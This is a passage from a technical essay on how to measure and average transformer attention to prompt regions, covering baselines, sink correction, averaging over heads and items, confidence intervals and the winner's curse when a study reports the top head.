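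The same problem arises in retrieval over long distances. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a 128,000-token text and measured attention when the model retrieved it. The distant tokens received 6.7% of the attention on average and 23.5% in layer 15. If four tokens or fewer shared that 23.5%, at least one exceeded the 5% threshold. How the threshold compares with uniform attention also depends on the prefix length. A weight of 5% is 102 times the uniform amount in a 2,048-token prefix, but exactly the uniform amount in a 20-token one.

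Any cut-off on the weights being measured removes the largest values, which biases the lift downwards for the regions where a head's attention is most concentrated. It's safer to list the sinks beforehand, using unrelated prompts. The list can include any token that attracts heavy attention from most query tokens in most texts, or that has an extremely large representation. Researchers can then report the lift with and without the listed tokens.

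### Matching for distance

To account for distance, Oskin compares each key with other keys equally far back. His lift is the attention on a key divided by the same head's average attention at that distance, leaving out the sinks. A value of 1 means the head gives the key as much attention as it usually gives to tokens that far back.

Oskin used it to study how heads respond to repeated text. Suppose the passage contains "the old coach" and, much later, "the old". When the later "old" is the query token, the earlier "coach" follows a match of two tokens, because the two tokens before it are the same as the two most recent ones. A head that attends to "coach" can help the model predict that the phrase will continue as it did before. He measured the lift on such keys over 192 million pairs of query tokens and keys.

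| Heads | One-token match | Two-token match | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024, weighted by attention mass | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

On average, heads gave a key that followed a two-token match nearly four times the usual attention for its distance. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 on one-token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times higher on longer matches.

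A comparison with uniform attention could hide this preference. Distant tokens in these passages usually have a lift of about 0.2, so one that gets 3.8 times the usual attention has a lift of roughly 0.8. Because that is below 1, the heads would seem to attend to the token slightly less than expected.

The method also works for regions. For each token in the region, the researcher looks up the head's average weight at that token's distance, then adds these averages to get the expected mass. The distance-matched lift is the actual mass divided by the expected mass. In the 200-token example, the expected mass is 2.0%, so a region that gets 2.0% has a lift of 1.

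The averages must come from other texts. A document that spans 1,000 to 1,199 tokens back contains every token in the prompt at those distances, so using the prompt's own average would compare the document with itself. The other texts should also resemble the prompt in length and kind, since a head may attend differently to distant code than to a distant chapter of a novel.

The averages also include any real reading the heads did in those texts, so a lift of 1 means typical attention for that distance, which can include some use of the content.

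Where no suitable texts exist, a formula could replace the averages. Anson and colleagues designed an attention mechanism in which tokens 10 to 100 back get about as much attention in total as tokens 100 to 1,000 back, and so on. The expected weight on a token t places back, before normalisation, is proportional to 1/(t/τ + 1). With τ = 10, which worked best for them, and a 2,048-token prefix, this baseline would assign 3.4% of the attention to a 200-token region starting 1,000 tokens back, compared with 9.8% under uniform attention. But they proposed the formula as a goal for new models. It doesn't describe how existing models distribute their attention, and it doesn't account for sinks.

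### Putting other text in the same place

One can also replace the region with filler at the same position and measure the attention again. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, gave Vicuna-7B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention per token was higher for documents near the beginning and end than for those in the middle. The pattern remained when they shuffled the documents, so it came largely from position.

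To correct for this, they put a dummy document in each position and subtracted its attention from the real document's. They then ranked the documents and checked how often the one with the answer, which they had placed in the middle, ranked in the top three.

| Ranking | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 30% | 15% |
| Attention per token | 36.4% | 20.5% |
| Attention per token minus the dummy's | 74.3% | 68.3% |

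Within one prompt, attention per token is lift divided by the prefix length, so the second row also shows how well lift ranks documents, which was barely better than chance. After Hsieh and colleagues removed the effect of position, the same attention weights located the right document more than two-thirds of the time. This is strong evidence that a uniform baseline can hide a response to content, at least for distant or middle regions.

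The subtraction assumes that attention to a document is the sum of a relevance part and a position part. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on 100 examples. When one document got more attention at position A than at position B, a second document did too in 83% of cases. When one document got more attention than another at position A, it also did at position B in 72% of cases. Chance would give 50% on both tests, so relevance and position can be separated, but only roughly.

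It isn't clear that subtracting is better than dividing. Hsieh and colleagues also tried a version in which the two parts multiply, and it fitted almost equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.76. For a single head, the softmax formula suggests a ratio. Let W be the sum of exp(score) over the region's tokens, W₀ the same sum for the filler, and Z the sum over the rest of the prefix. The masses are m = W/(W + Z) and m₀ = W₀/(W₀ + Z), and if Z stays the same:

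[m/(1 − m)] / [m₀/(1 − m₀)] = W/W₀

This ratio of odds isolates the effect of the region's text. The isolation is exact only in the first layer, because in later layers the tokens after the region, including the query token, already carry information from the region. When both masses are small, the ratio is close to m/m₀.

Oskin's results show that heads respond strongly to repeated phrases, so filler that shares wording with the question will raise the baseline. Ordinary text of the same length on an unrelated subject is better, and using several fillers shows how much the result depends on the choice.

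### Asking an empty question

The researcher can also keep the region and change the query. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, do this to rank search results. They put the documents in a prompt, followed by the search query, and add up the attention from the query's tokens to each document token over all layers and heads. They then replace the search query with "N/A", measure again, and subtract the second measurement from the first. This removes attention that doesn't depend on the search query, much of it to punctuation and other tokens irrelevant to the ranking. Finally, they drop tokens whose difference is unusually negative and add up the remaining differences for each document.

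Because the documents come before the query, they are identical in both runs, and the model can reuse its stored keys and values. The second measurement adds only about 30% to the compute. The document's position and wording also stay the same, so there is no filler to choose.

On a set of search benchmarks scored out of 100, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 60.4 with the method and 52.0 when asked to write out a ranking. The gap came largely from a few benchmarks with many queries. When each benchmark counted equally, the scores were 49.1 and 48.6. These scores are for the method as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much the empty question contributed.

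Even when each query token's weights sum to one, a document with twice as many tokens receives twice the mass under even attention. This normalisation therefore doesn't prevent a bias towards long documents, although Chen and colleagues also claim that it does. The subtraction in their method does help, because a document that gets the same attention from both queries scores about zero at any length.

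The method assumes that attention under an empty question is pure bias. That is a reasonable assumption for search results, which matter only if they answer the query, but a poor one for a system prompt. An instruction to answer in French applies to every question, and the model may need to read it just as much after "N/A" as after a real request. Subtracting one attention score from the other would then make the instruction look unread. Replacing the instruction with filler is the better test here because it measures whether the region's content makes a difference, whatever the question.

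The wording of the empty question may matter as well. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) takes up this subject.

### Using the head's own average

Uniform attention is one of many possible reference distributions. Viganò and colleagues compared five in a method that uses attention patterns to estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. The first gave every token equal weight. The second gave the token at position l a weight of 1/l, which favours the start of the text and so allows for a sink. The third used the frequency of each token in the text, and the fourth used a property of the model's output vocabulary. The last was the head's own average row, which is the attention each token receives, averaged over all query tokens.

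They scored each version on how well its estimates picked out bad answers, where higher is better. For questions, the uniform reference scored 0.366, the positional one 0.403 and the head's average row 0.383. For summaries, the scores were 0.420, 0.477 and 0.507. The uniform reference was the worst of the five for questions and nearly the worst for summaries, so the choice of baseline can matter in practice. But this test covered only uncertainty estimates on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and doesn't establish which baseline is best for measuring attention to a region.

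The average row can be adapted by dividing a region's mass from one query token by its average mass from other query tokens. This ratio shows whether the token attends to the region more than the others do. It largely corrects for sinks, since their averages are also high. The average should include only tokens after the region, because earlier ones can't attend to it and their zeros would inflate the ratio. Distance also affects the ratio, since a token just after the region will usually give it more weight than one much further on. If every token in a long answer attends equally to the system prompt, each gets a ratio of 1, however much attention that is.

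## How should the measure be averaged over heads and items?

A model with 1,024 heads gives 1,024 lifts for a single region, query token and prompt. A study of 200 prompts therefore produces more than 200,000 lifts, even if it measures only one region and one query token in each. To report a result, the researcher has to combine these lifts across heads and items, where an item is one prompt or document. The rule for combining them can move the result from below 1 to well above it.

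### Averaging over heads

Within a single item, a region's token share is the same for every head that can attend to the whole prefix. Averaging these heads' lifts therefore gives the same result as dividing their average attention mass by the token share. For example, if a region has 5% of the tokens and two heads put 2% and 10% of their attention on it, their lifts are 0.4 and 2, which average 1.2. Their average mass is 6%, and 6% divided by 5% is also 1.2.

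Heads with a limited window are an exception because their prefix is shorter. For a region outside the window, it makes sense to average over only the full-attention layers and to say so.

Sink correction breaks the equality even when all heads have the same prefix. It divides each head's mass by the attention that the head has left after its sinks, and this varies a great deal between heads. Suppose again that the region has 5% of the tokens. (The sink is one token in a long prefix, so removing it hardly changes that share.)

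| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on the sink | 95% | 0% |
| Mass on the region | 4% | 5% |
| Plain lift | 0.8 | 1 |
| Region's share of the non-sink attention | 80% | 5% |
| Sink-corrected lift | 16 | 1 |

The two corrected lifts average 8.5. But if the researcher first pools the non-sink attention of both heads, the region receives 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 of a total of 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, or 8.6%. Dividing by the uniform baseline of 5% gives a lift of about 1.7.

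The 8.5 measures how strongly the average head favours the region among non-sink tokens, with each head counted equally however little attention it gives those tokens. The 1.7 measures how much of all the non-sink attention goes to the region. It is also an average of 16 and 1, but with each head weighted by its non-sink mass, so head B counts twenty times as much as head A.

Pooling is the better default for most questions about how much a token reads a region. If head A put 99.9% of its attention on the sink and 0.08% on the region, it would hardly be attending to the region, but its corrected lift would still be 16 and the equal-weighted average would still be 8.5. The pooled lift would fall to 1.01. The equal-weighted average is suited to describing what the heads are tuned to attend to. A researcher who uses it should set and report a minimum non-sink mass for including a head.

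Pooling is also biased, because it gives more weight to heads with small sinks. In Mistral-7B, 323 of the 1,024 heads hold half of the non-sink attention, according to Oskin, so a pooled figure for that model depends heavily on them.

### The case for averaging all the heads

Averaging over all heads means the researcher doesn't have to choose which heads to include. The best evidence that this average measures something real comes from *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026). For each of 850 documents, the paper calculates how much attention every token received, averaged over all heads and query tokens. It weights each head's attention to a token by the size of the vector the head writes from that token.

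They did this in 67 models from many developers, ranging from 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters, and compared each model's ranking of the tokens with the consensus of the others. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the consensus came from a different document, the correlation was 0.02. The average therefore reflects something about the particular text on which unrelated models agree. This check isn't possible for single heads, because a head in one model has no counterpart in another.

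Maiorca and colleagues also compared the averaged attention with the model's Jacobian, which measures how much each output would change if an input token's vector changed slightly. In a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation averaged 0.64 over 85 documents, compared with 0.53 without the weighting by vector size.

Their explanation starts from a single layer whose attention weights stay fixed. Each head makes the output depend on a token in proportion to the attention weight it gives that token, and the heads' contributions add up. Adding the sizes of the contributions gives roughly the size of their sum, as long as the heads don't cancel each other out. There was little cancelling in four fully trained models, where the sum was at most 17% smaller than it would have been if the contributions had pointed in unrelated directions.

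These results concern the ranking of tokens across a whole document, averaged over every query token. They don't show that an all-head average is equally informative about how much one query token attends to one region. A correlation of 0.53 for plain attention also leaves a lot unexplained.

### What the average hides

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-Aware Core-Set Selection*, object to uniform averaging because it blurs what individual heads do. Their transformer processes brain scans, but their argument is mathematical and applies to any attention weights. If each head attends only to its own separate set of tokens, the average row covers all of those sets, and its entropy (how widely the attention is spread) is higher than that of the most concentrated head. For example, if one head puts all its attention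 on token 3 and another puts all its attention on token 8, each has an entropy of zero, but their average is split evenly between the two tokens and has an entropy of one bit.

Heads in a language model never attend to completely separate sets of tokens, because softmax gives every token in the prefix some weight. But the result about entropy holds whenever the heads differ at all, even if their sets overlap.

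How much the blurring matters depends on how the heads differ. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that in long texts, heads mostly favour the same tokens, except in the first layer, and differ more in how concentrated their attention is. If so, averaging over heads preserves which tokens receive attention better than it preserves how concentrated each head's attention is.

Averaging the attention rows over heads doesn't distort the average mass on a region, because mass is a sum of weights, so the mass of the average row equals the average of the heads' masses. But it does lose the distribution of mass across heads. Suppose a region has 1% of the tokens. In one model, all 1,000 heads put 1% of their attention on it. In another, 990 heads put 0.5% on it and ten heads put 50.5% on it. Both models have an average lift of exactly 1, but only the second has heads that specialise in the region.

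In some models the average may not describe any head. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much attention each head in the BLOOM family of language models puts on the first token. Most heads were either near 0 or above 0.8. In a version with 384 heads, 139 put more than half of their attention there. If, for example, 60% of a model's heads put 5% of their attention on the first token and 40% put 85% there, the average is 37%, which isn't close to the value for any head.

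The split in BLOOM isn't quite as clean as Schallon describes. The paper describes 18 heads that share a position within their layers, and each puts between 17% and 67% of its attention on the first token. The measurement also used one diagnostic prompt, although Schallon reports that the results are stable across prompts. Still, an average for such a model mixes two very different groups, so its value depends on how many heads are in each group as well as on what each group does.

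The all-head average should therefore be the headline figure when the question is how much attention the region receives in the model as a whole. It doesn't show how that attention is distributed across heads, so another measure is needed for that.

### Layer profiles, quantiles and standardised scores

A layer profile averages the heads within each layer and reports one lift per layer. Leng and colleagues calculated their region masses for each layer as well as averaged over all layers. Layers can behave very differently. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) gave Mistral-7B a list of key-value pairs and asked it for the value that went with one key. In the earlier layers, average attention went to the beginning or end of the list regardless of where the right pair was. It followed the right pair only from layer 14 onwards. Even in layer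 15, only some heads followed it, so a layer profile can still hide specialised heads.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compare both levels of detail with a causal test. They examined Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often followed the name. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A marker token in front of each option collects the information for that option's score.

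Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its option's name, a few layers at a time. In one version of the model, blocking it in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the rate at which the model followed the name from 67% to 16%. Across layers, the amount of attention from markers to names, averaged over heads, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking. Across individual heads, the correlation between attention and causal effect was 0.01.

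In this model, then, the layer profile pointed to roughly the right depth, but ranking the heads by attention would not have helped find the ones that mattered. Part of the near-zero correlation may be noise. Removing any one head changed the rate by at most 8.8 percentage points. Khan and colleagues ranked the heads on 80 questions, so a single changed answer moves the rate by 1.25 points. With many small effects, the order of most heads would be uncertain. The result also comes from one architecture and synthetic questions.

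Models differ in depth, so comparing their layer profiles requires matching layers by relative depth. Maiorca and colleagues divided each model's layers into ten groups, with the first group always covering the first tenth of the network, and compared how much of the total attention-weighted output came from each group. The correlation between profiles was 0.99 for two halves of the documents in the same model, but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. A layer number that matters in one model is therefore a weak guide to where to look in another.

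Quantiles show how lift is distributed across heads. In the invented model with ten specialists, the median lift is 0.5 and the mean is 1, which suggests that a minority of heads have much higher lifts. But the 90th percentile is also 0.5, so the usual quantiles don't reveal the specialists. It helps to also report the proportion of heads above a fixed lift and the proportion of the region's attention that comes from them. In this model, 1% of the heads have a lift above 2, and they account for just over half of the attention on the region.

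The order of steps matters again with quantiles. Averaging each head over items and then taking the 90th percentile across heads describes the heads' usual behaviour. If the percentile is instead taken within each item and then averaged, the result is the average value at that rank, which different heads may occupy in different items. This second figure is usually higher, because some heads rise in the ranking by chance in each item.

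Researchers can also standardise lifts within a layer by subtracting the layer's mean from each head's lift and dividing by the layer's standard deviation. This is useful for finding heads that differ from the others in their layer. The sinks' share of attention varies with depth, so a lift of 0.3 might be unusual in one layer and ordinary in another.

Standardised scores can't show how much the model attends to the region, since their mean is zero in every layer. They can also make trivial differences look large. If all the heads in a layer have lifts between 0.010 and 0.012, one of them may still score 2 or 3. With k heads, the highest possible score is (k − 1)/√k, which is 3.75 for 16 heads and 7.9 for 64. A cut-off of 4 would therefore select nothing in a model with 16 heads per layer, however specialised its heads were.

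### Averaging over items

Token share usually differs between items. For example, the same 100-token system prompt makes up a larger share of a short conversation than of a long one. Even the plain lift therefore depends on whether we divide or average first.

| Item | Prefix length | Token share | Mass | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| B | 20,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 6 |

The mean of the two lifts is 3.25, and their geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 6, is 1.73. Dividing the mean mass (4%) by the mean token share (5.25%) gives 0.76. The system prompt therefore gets more than the uniform amount by the first two methods and about a quarter less by the third.

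Each of these figures is calculated correctly. The ratio of means weights each item's lift by its token share, so item A has 95% of the weight. The mean of the lifts weights both items equally, but a lift of 6 raises the average much more than a lift of 0.5 lowers it. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the lifts, so an item at half the uniform amount exactly offsets one at twice that amount.

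An easy mistake is to divide the mean mass by a baseline pooled over both items. Together they have 200 system-prompt tokens out of 21,000, or 0.95%, which gives a ratio of 4.2. This ratio is inconsistent because the pooled baseline weights each item by its length, while the mean mass weights the items equally.

The ratio of means fits questions about a total, such as whether a region received more attention over a whole set of prompts than uniform attention would have given it. It is also less sensitive than the mean of the lifts to extreme values from items where the region is very small. Suppose the region has 10% of the tokens and a lift of 1 in each of 99 items, and in one more item it has 0.01% of the tokens and happens to get 0.5% of the attention, a lift of 50. That item raises the mean of the lifts to 1.49, but the ratio of means only to about 1.0005.

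The mean of the lifts works when every item should count equally and the items have similar token shares. *EWAM* used it for the robot-control model, calculating each task's lift from that task's own token counts and weighting all 50 tasks equally. The geometric mean works better when lifts vary by factors of ten or more, or when the researcher wants to compare two conditions by their ratio. Because it relies on logarithms, it needs a floor for very small lifts.

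Items as different as A and B are best reported separately, with different figures for short, medium and long prefixes. These show how the lift changes with length, which any single average hides.

### The same dispute in citation analysis

People who evaluate research have argued over the same choice. To compare groups in different fields, they divide the citations a group's publications received by the typical number for the field. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies in Leiden long used a ratio of averages, which *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010) defended against the charge that it was invalid. Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, then recommended an average of ratios because it has a property they call consistency, which means that if two groups have equally many publications,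 adding the same publication to both can't change which group ranks higher.

The ratio of means lacks this property for attention too. Suppose one model is tested on an item where the region has 10% of the tokens and gets 10% of the attention, and a second model is tested on an item where the region has 1% of the tokens and gets 1.2%. Their lifts are 1 and 1.2, so the second model ranks higher. Both are then tested on another item, where the region has 10% of the tokens and gets 2% of each model's attention. The ratios of means become 0.60 for the first model and 0.29 for the second, which reverses the order even though both models have the same lift on the new item. The means of the lifts are 0.6 and 0.7, which keeps the original order.

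This is a strong reason to give both models the same items. If they also split the text into the same tokens, the mean token shares are equal, and the ratio of means ranks the models by average mass.

Changing the kind of ratio doesn't solve the problem of extreme values. *Turning the tables in citation analysis one more time* (2011) objected that the new indicator, like the old one, relied on arithmetic means of highly skewed citation counts. The same objection applies to lifts, which are often just as skewed. Reporting the median and quartiles over items shows whether a few items are responsible for the mean.

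### Several query tokens in one item

A 500-word answer has hundreds of query tokens, and the prefix grows with each one, so the token share of a prompt region falls as the answer gets longer. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt includes a 200-token system prompt, and the model writes a 1,000-token reply. The system prompt's token share drops from 20% to 10% over the reply and averages 13.9%. A researcher who averages the attention mass over the reply should divide it by the average share. Dividing by the final 10% would make uniform attention look like a lift of 1.39.

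The error is largest for regions at the very start. From the ith position, uniform attention gives the first token a weight of 1/i. As *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) notes, the right baseline for an average over all T positions in a text is therefore the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/T. For a 2,048-token text this is 0.40%, about eight times 1/2,048.

That paper found that the first token received 22.5% of the attention in the standard version of a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over layers, heads and query tokens. If the texts were 2,048 tokens long, the lift would be 56 with the correct baseline and 461 with the final position's baseline.

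The researcher can average the measure over each item's query tokens, then average the resulting values over items. Pooling all query tokens from all items instead would give an item with a 1,000-token answer a hundred times the weight of one with a ten-token answer. That weighting may suit a study of tokens in general, but in a study of prompts it lets the longest answers determine the result.

### How certain is the average?

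The uncertainty should be calculated from the number of items, because the 1,024 lifts from one prompt aren't independent. All the heads process the same text, and later heads read the output of earlier ones, so an unusual prompt can shift many lifts at once. If it shifted them all equally, treating the heads as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024. Neighbouring query tokens aren't independent either, since their prefixes overlap.

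Averaging over heads adds no sampling error, because the researcher has measured every head in the model. The prompts, however, are a sample of the many that the researcher could have used.

To bootstrap a confidence interval from a set of 200 items, the researcher draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the final figure from the items drawn. All of an item's heads and query tokens stay with it, as does its token share. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only items A and B to draw from, the ratio of means would be 0.5, 0.76 or 6, a range too wide to establish much.

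When several measurements share a source, the bootstrap should draw whole sources. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, had models answer each question several times. For their main comparisons, they averaged the answers to each question before averaging over questions, and their bootstrap drew whole questions with all their answers. Likewise, if twenty prompts use the same document, the bootstrap should draw documents.

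Using the same items in two conditions makes the comparison between them more precise. Khan and colleagues tested Laya on 951 questions before and after they trained it further. It followed the misplaced name on 52.7% of the questions before (95% interval 49.5% to 55.8%) and 58.8% after (55.6% to 61.9%), and the intervals overlap slightly. Comparing the two versions question by question gives a difference of 6.1 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.8, which excludes zero.

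For attention, a paired comparison might use each prompt twice, once with the real returns policy and once with filler of the same length in its place. The passage's share of the tokens is the same both times and cancels, so the ratio of the two lifts equals the ratio of the two attention masses. The researcher can average the logarithm of this ratio over items and bootstrap the result.

An interval computed over items reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Khan and colleagues repeated their training with three other random seeds, and the resulting models followed the name at rates of 54.6%, 47.8% and 55.8%. One of these rates is lower than the rate before training, so the increase of 6.1 points may be due more to one training run than to the training method. A claim about a method or a family of models needs several trained models, with models rather than items as the units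 of analysis.

### Allowing for position

Position in the text can create a pattern in the averages that is unrelated to content. Liu and colleagues studied how the first word of a model's written reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", affects what the model writes later. They swapped this word, kept the text after it the same, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at each later position. They also measured how much attention each later position put on the first word.

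The two measures tended to rise together. Within an answer, their rank correlation averaged between 0.32 and 0.40, depending on the model, the dataset and the word. If both declined as the answer went on, that alone would produce a correlation, so Liu and colleagues removed the linear trend over position from both. The correlations fell only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.38, so a steady decline explains little of the relationship.

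They also converted attention to percentiles within each answer, which keeps answers with high attention throughout from dominating the average. At the 10% of positions where the probabilities changed most, attention to the first word was at the 77th to 82nd percentile on average.

A straight-line fit can't remove every effect of position. Under uniform attention, the weight on the first word falls as 1/n, quickly at first and then more slowly. Dividing by token share removes that curve, and position bins can account for other shapes.

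Maiorca and colleagues cut each document into 50 equal bins and removed the average of each bin before comparing models. Without this step, the models might have seemed to agree only because they all attend heavily to the beginning of a text.

Bins can also serve as the regions themselves. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, wanted to know where certain heads attend in prompts of different lengths. These were the heads that responded most to a task vector, a vector that researchers add to a model's internal state to make it perform a task without examples. Yang and colleagues divided each prompt into eight equal bins and averaged each bin's share of the attention over prompts. Compared with randomly chosen heads, the selected heads put less attention on the first token and more on the end of the prompt. (How to select heads fairly is a separate problem.)

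When the eight bins are equal, each has one eighth of the tokens in every prompt, up to rounding, so its lift is always eight times its mass. The mean of the lifts then equals the ratio of means, so either can be reported.

The disadvantage is that the same bin covers a different number of tokens in prompts of different lengths. In a 512-token prompt, the last of eight bins contains the nearest 64 tokens, where heads put much of their attention whatever the text. In an 8,192-token prompt, it contains 1,024 tokens, most much further away. Bins also ignore the boundaries between system prompt, document and question. They are useful for showing a general preference for the beginning or end of a text, but a study of a particular region needs that region's boundaries.

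### Why the rule has to be stated: the CODI figure

*CODI* (2025) trains a language model to reason in six internal vectors, called continuous thoughts, instead of written steps. One figure lists the ten tokens that each thought attends to most while the model solves an arithmetic problem. The second thought, for example, attends to "1" and "7", and the paper connects this with the "7" that the thought represents when converted back into words.

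Neither the figure's caption nor the discussion of it explains how the authors combined the heads. The lists could come from one head, or from an average over one layer or the whole model. When a reader later asked, one of the authors said they used the average over all layers and heads, without further processing.

Averaging over heads and taking the highest weight in any head can rank tokens differently. Suppose a model has four heads. Three of them put 40% of their attention on "7" and 2% on "1", while the fourth puts 5% on "7" and 90% on "1". Averaging ranks "7" first with 31% and "1" second with 24%, while taking the highest weight ranks "1" first with 90%. Both rankings are accurate, but a reader who didn't know which rule was used could draw opposite conclusions from them about which number mattered more.

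*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also examines models trained with CODI and does state how it averages. Its attention maps show individual heads unless it notes otherwise, often averaged over a batch of examples. In a small model with three layers and two heads per layer, it found that several heads attend strongly from the position just before the answer to the last input. This result is for individual heads, so it can't be compared directly with the lists in *CODI*, which average over all heads.

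Without the rule, other researchers also can't repeat the measurement on a control model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) used such controls to test another apparent sign of step-by-step reasoning in CODI, an alternating pattern in the words that successive thoughts represent. Models trained on ordinary written reasoning, without any continuous thoughts, showed a similar alternation, although its strength and timing differed. The lists of attended tokens need the same test before anyone can attribute them to CODI's training. To make that test possible, the caption would have had to say that the lists rank tokens by their attention weight averaged over all layers and heads, with sinks included, on a single problem.

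## Why does the most attentive head overstate a region's role?

Instead of averaging over heads, a researcher can report the top head, meaning the one head in the whole model with the largest attention mass or lift on the region. A search through a thousand heads will turn up a striking figure for almost any region, such as one head that puts 30% of its attention on the system prompt. That figure doesn't show that the researcher has found the part of the model that reads the system prompt. It may also be partly due to chance, another reasonable method may pick a different head, and the head may do only part of the reading.

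### Almost every region has a head with a high lift

A region's lift can average exactly 1 across a model's 1,024 heads while the most attentive head has a lift of about 15. This is typical if the lifts are independent and lognormal, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the logarithms has to be −0.5 for the lifts to average 1, so half the heads have a lift below exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The largest of 1,024 draws from a bell curve usually lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top lift is about exp(3.2 − 0.5), or 15.

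If the region has 2% of the tokens, a lift of 15 means the top head puts 30% of its attention on the region. That 30% is only about 1.5% of all the attention the region receives, because the other 1,023 heads also attend to it. Without the top head, the average lift would be 0.99.

The top lift also depends on how many heads the model has.

| Heads in the model | Typical top lift | Top head's share of the region's attention |
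|---|---|---|
| 144 | 8 | 5.6% |
| 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| 1,024 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 2,304 | 19 | 0.8% |

The top head's lift more than doubles from the smallest of these models to the largest, even though the average head attends to the region equally in both. The top head's share of the region's attention falls to a seventh.

The spread across heads matters even more. With 1,024 heads, lowering the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 gives a top lift of about 4, and raising it to 1.5 gives about 40. The average lift is 1 in every case.

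A standard deviation of 1 is realistic in at least one case. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, some of which gave a secret codeword that the model had to repeat later. When the model had to repeat the codeword, the 16 heads in the first layer put between 0.8% and 26.8% of their attention on it, and the logarithms of the 16 shares have a standard deviation of 0.95. Other models may well differ, because this is a single layer of a tiny model trained on a task that rewards specialised heads.

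Real heads also aren't independent. If 1,024 heads varied only as much as 144 independent ones would, the typical top lift would be 8. The exact number depends on how correlated the heads are, but the top lift can be high even when the average lift is 1.

### Choosing a head and measuring it on the same items

In the lognormal example, the heads really differ, so the top head would also have a high lift on new prompts. But one head can have the highest lift by chance even when all the heads are the same.

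Suppose the average lift of each of the 1,024 heads over an unlimited number of items, its true lift, is 1, and the standard deviation across items is 1.5. In a study of 20 items, each head's average has a standard error of 1.5/√20 = 0.34. The largest of the 1,024 averages will usually be about 3.2 standard errors too high, which gives a lift of 2.1. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that head runs from 1.4 to 2.7 and excludes the true value. On 20 new items, the same head's expected lift is 1.

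The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an analyst is most likely to pick a candidate when its estimate happens to be unusually high, so the chosen candidate's estimate is biased upwards. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for it, because it assumes that the analyst chose the candidate before seeing the estimates.

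More items reduce the bias. In the example, the top estimate would be about 1.3 with 200 items and about 1.1 with 2,000. Another remedy, which needs fewer items, is to choose the head on some items and measure it on others, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does with separate sets of prompts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) notes that splitting the sample should remove the problem if the estimates are unbiased, and shows how the problem can persist when they come from a biased fitted model. A head's average lift on new items is a plain average of measurements, so splitting works here.

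Researchers who have too few items to split can correct the estimate instead. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) give a correction that covers the top several candidates as well as the top one. It allows for any dependence between candidates, so it suits heads that all process the same text. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer another method and say its uses include estimating the importance of a model's most predictive features.

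Some of the difference between heads is real, so the top head's lift usually falls only part of the way back to the mean on new items. If half of the variance between heads' measured lifts is noise and the lifts roughly follow a bell curve, the top head will lose half of its lead over the mean on average.

A researcher can estimate the noise by splitting the items into halves, measuring every head on each half and correlating the two sets of results. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) does this for heads' attention statistics and for the effects of removing heads. For the removal effects, it treats a correlation of 0.6 or more as reliable and one below 0.3 as too low to interpret.

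Noise is sometimes a minor problem. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranked 1,600 heads by their importance for a task on patients' notes, using 94 patients. When it split the patients in half at random, the two resulting rankings typically had the same top eight heads and shared 36 or 37 of the top forty.

Choosing the top head separately for each item overstates a region's role more than choosing one head for the whole set. Suppose head A has lifts of 3 and 1 on two items, and head B has lifts of 1 and 3. Each head averages 2, but taking the higher lift on each item gives an average of 3. This average can never be lower than that of the best single head, because the top head's lift on each item is at least as high as any other head's.

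If the lifts in the 20-item example are lognormal, with the same mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1.5, the top head of 1,024 has a lift of about 18 in a typical item, even though no head has a true lift above 1. Adding items doesn't lower the 18. An attention map of the most striking head on a single prompt has the same problem, because it shows the maximum for one item.

### Another method may pick another head

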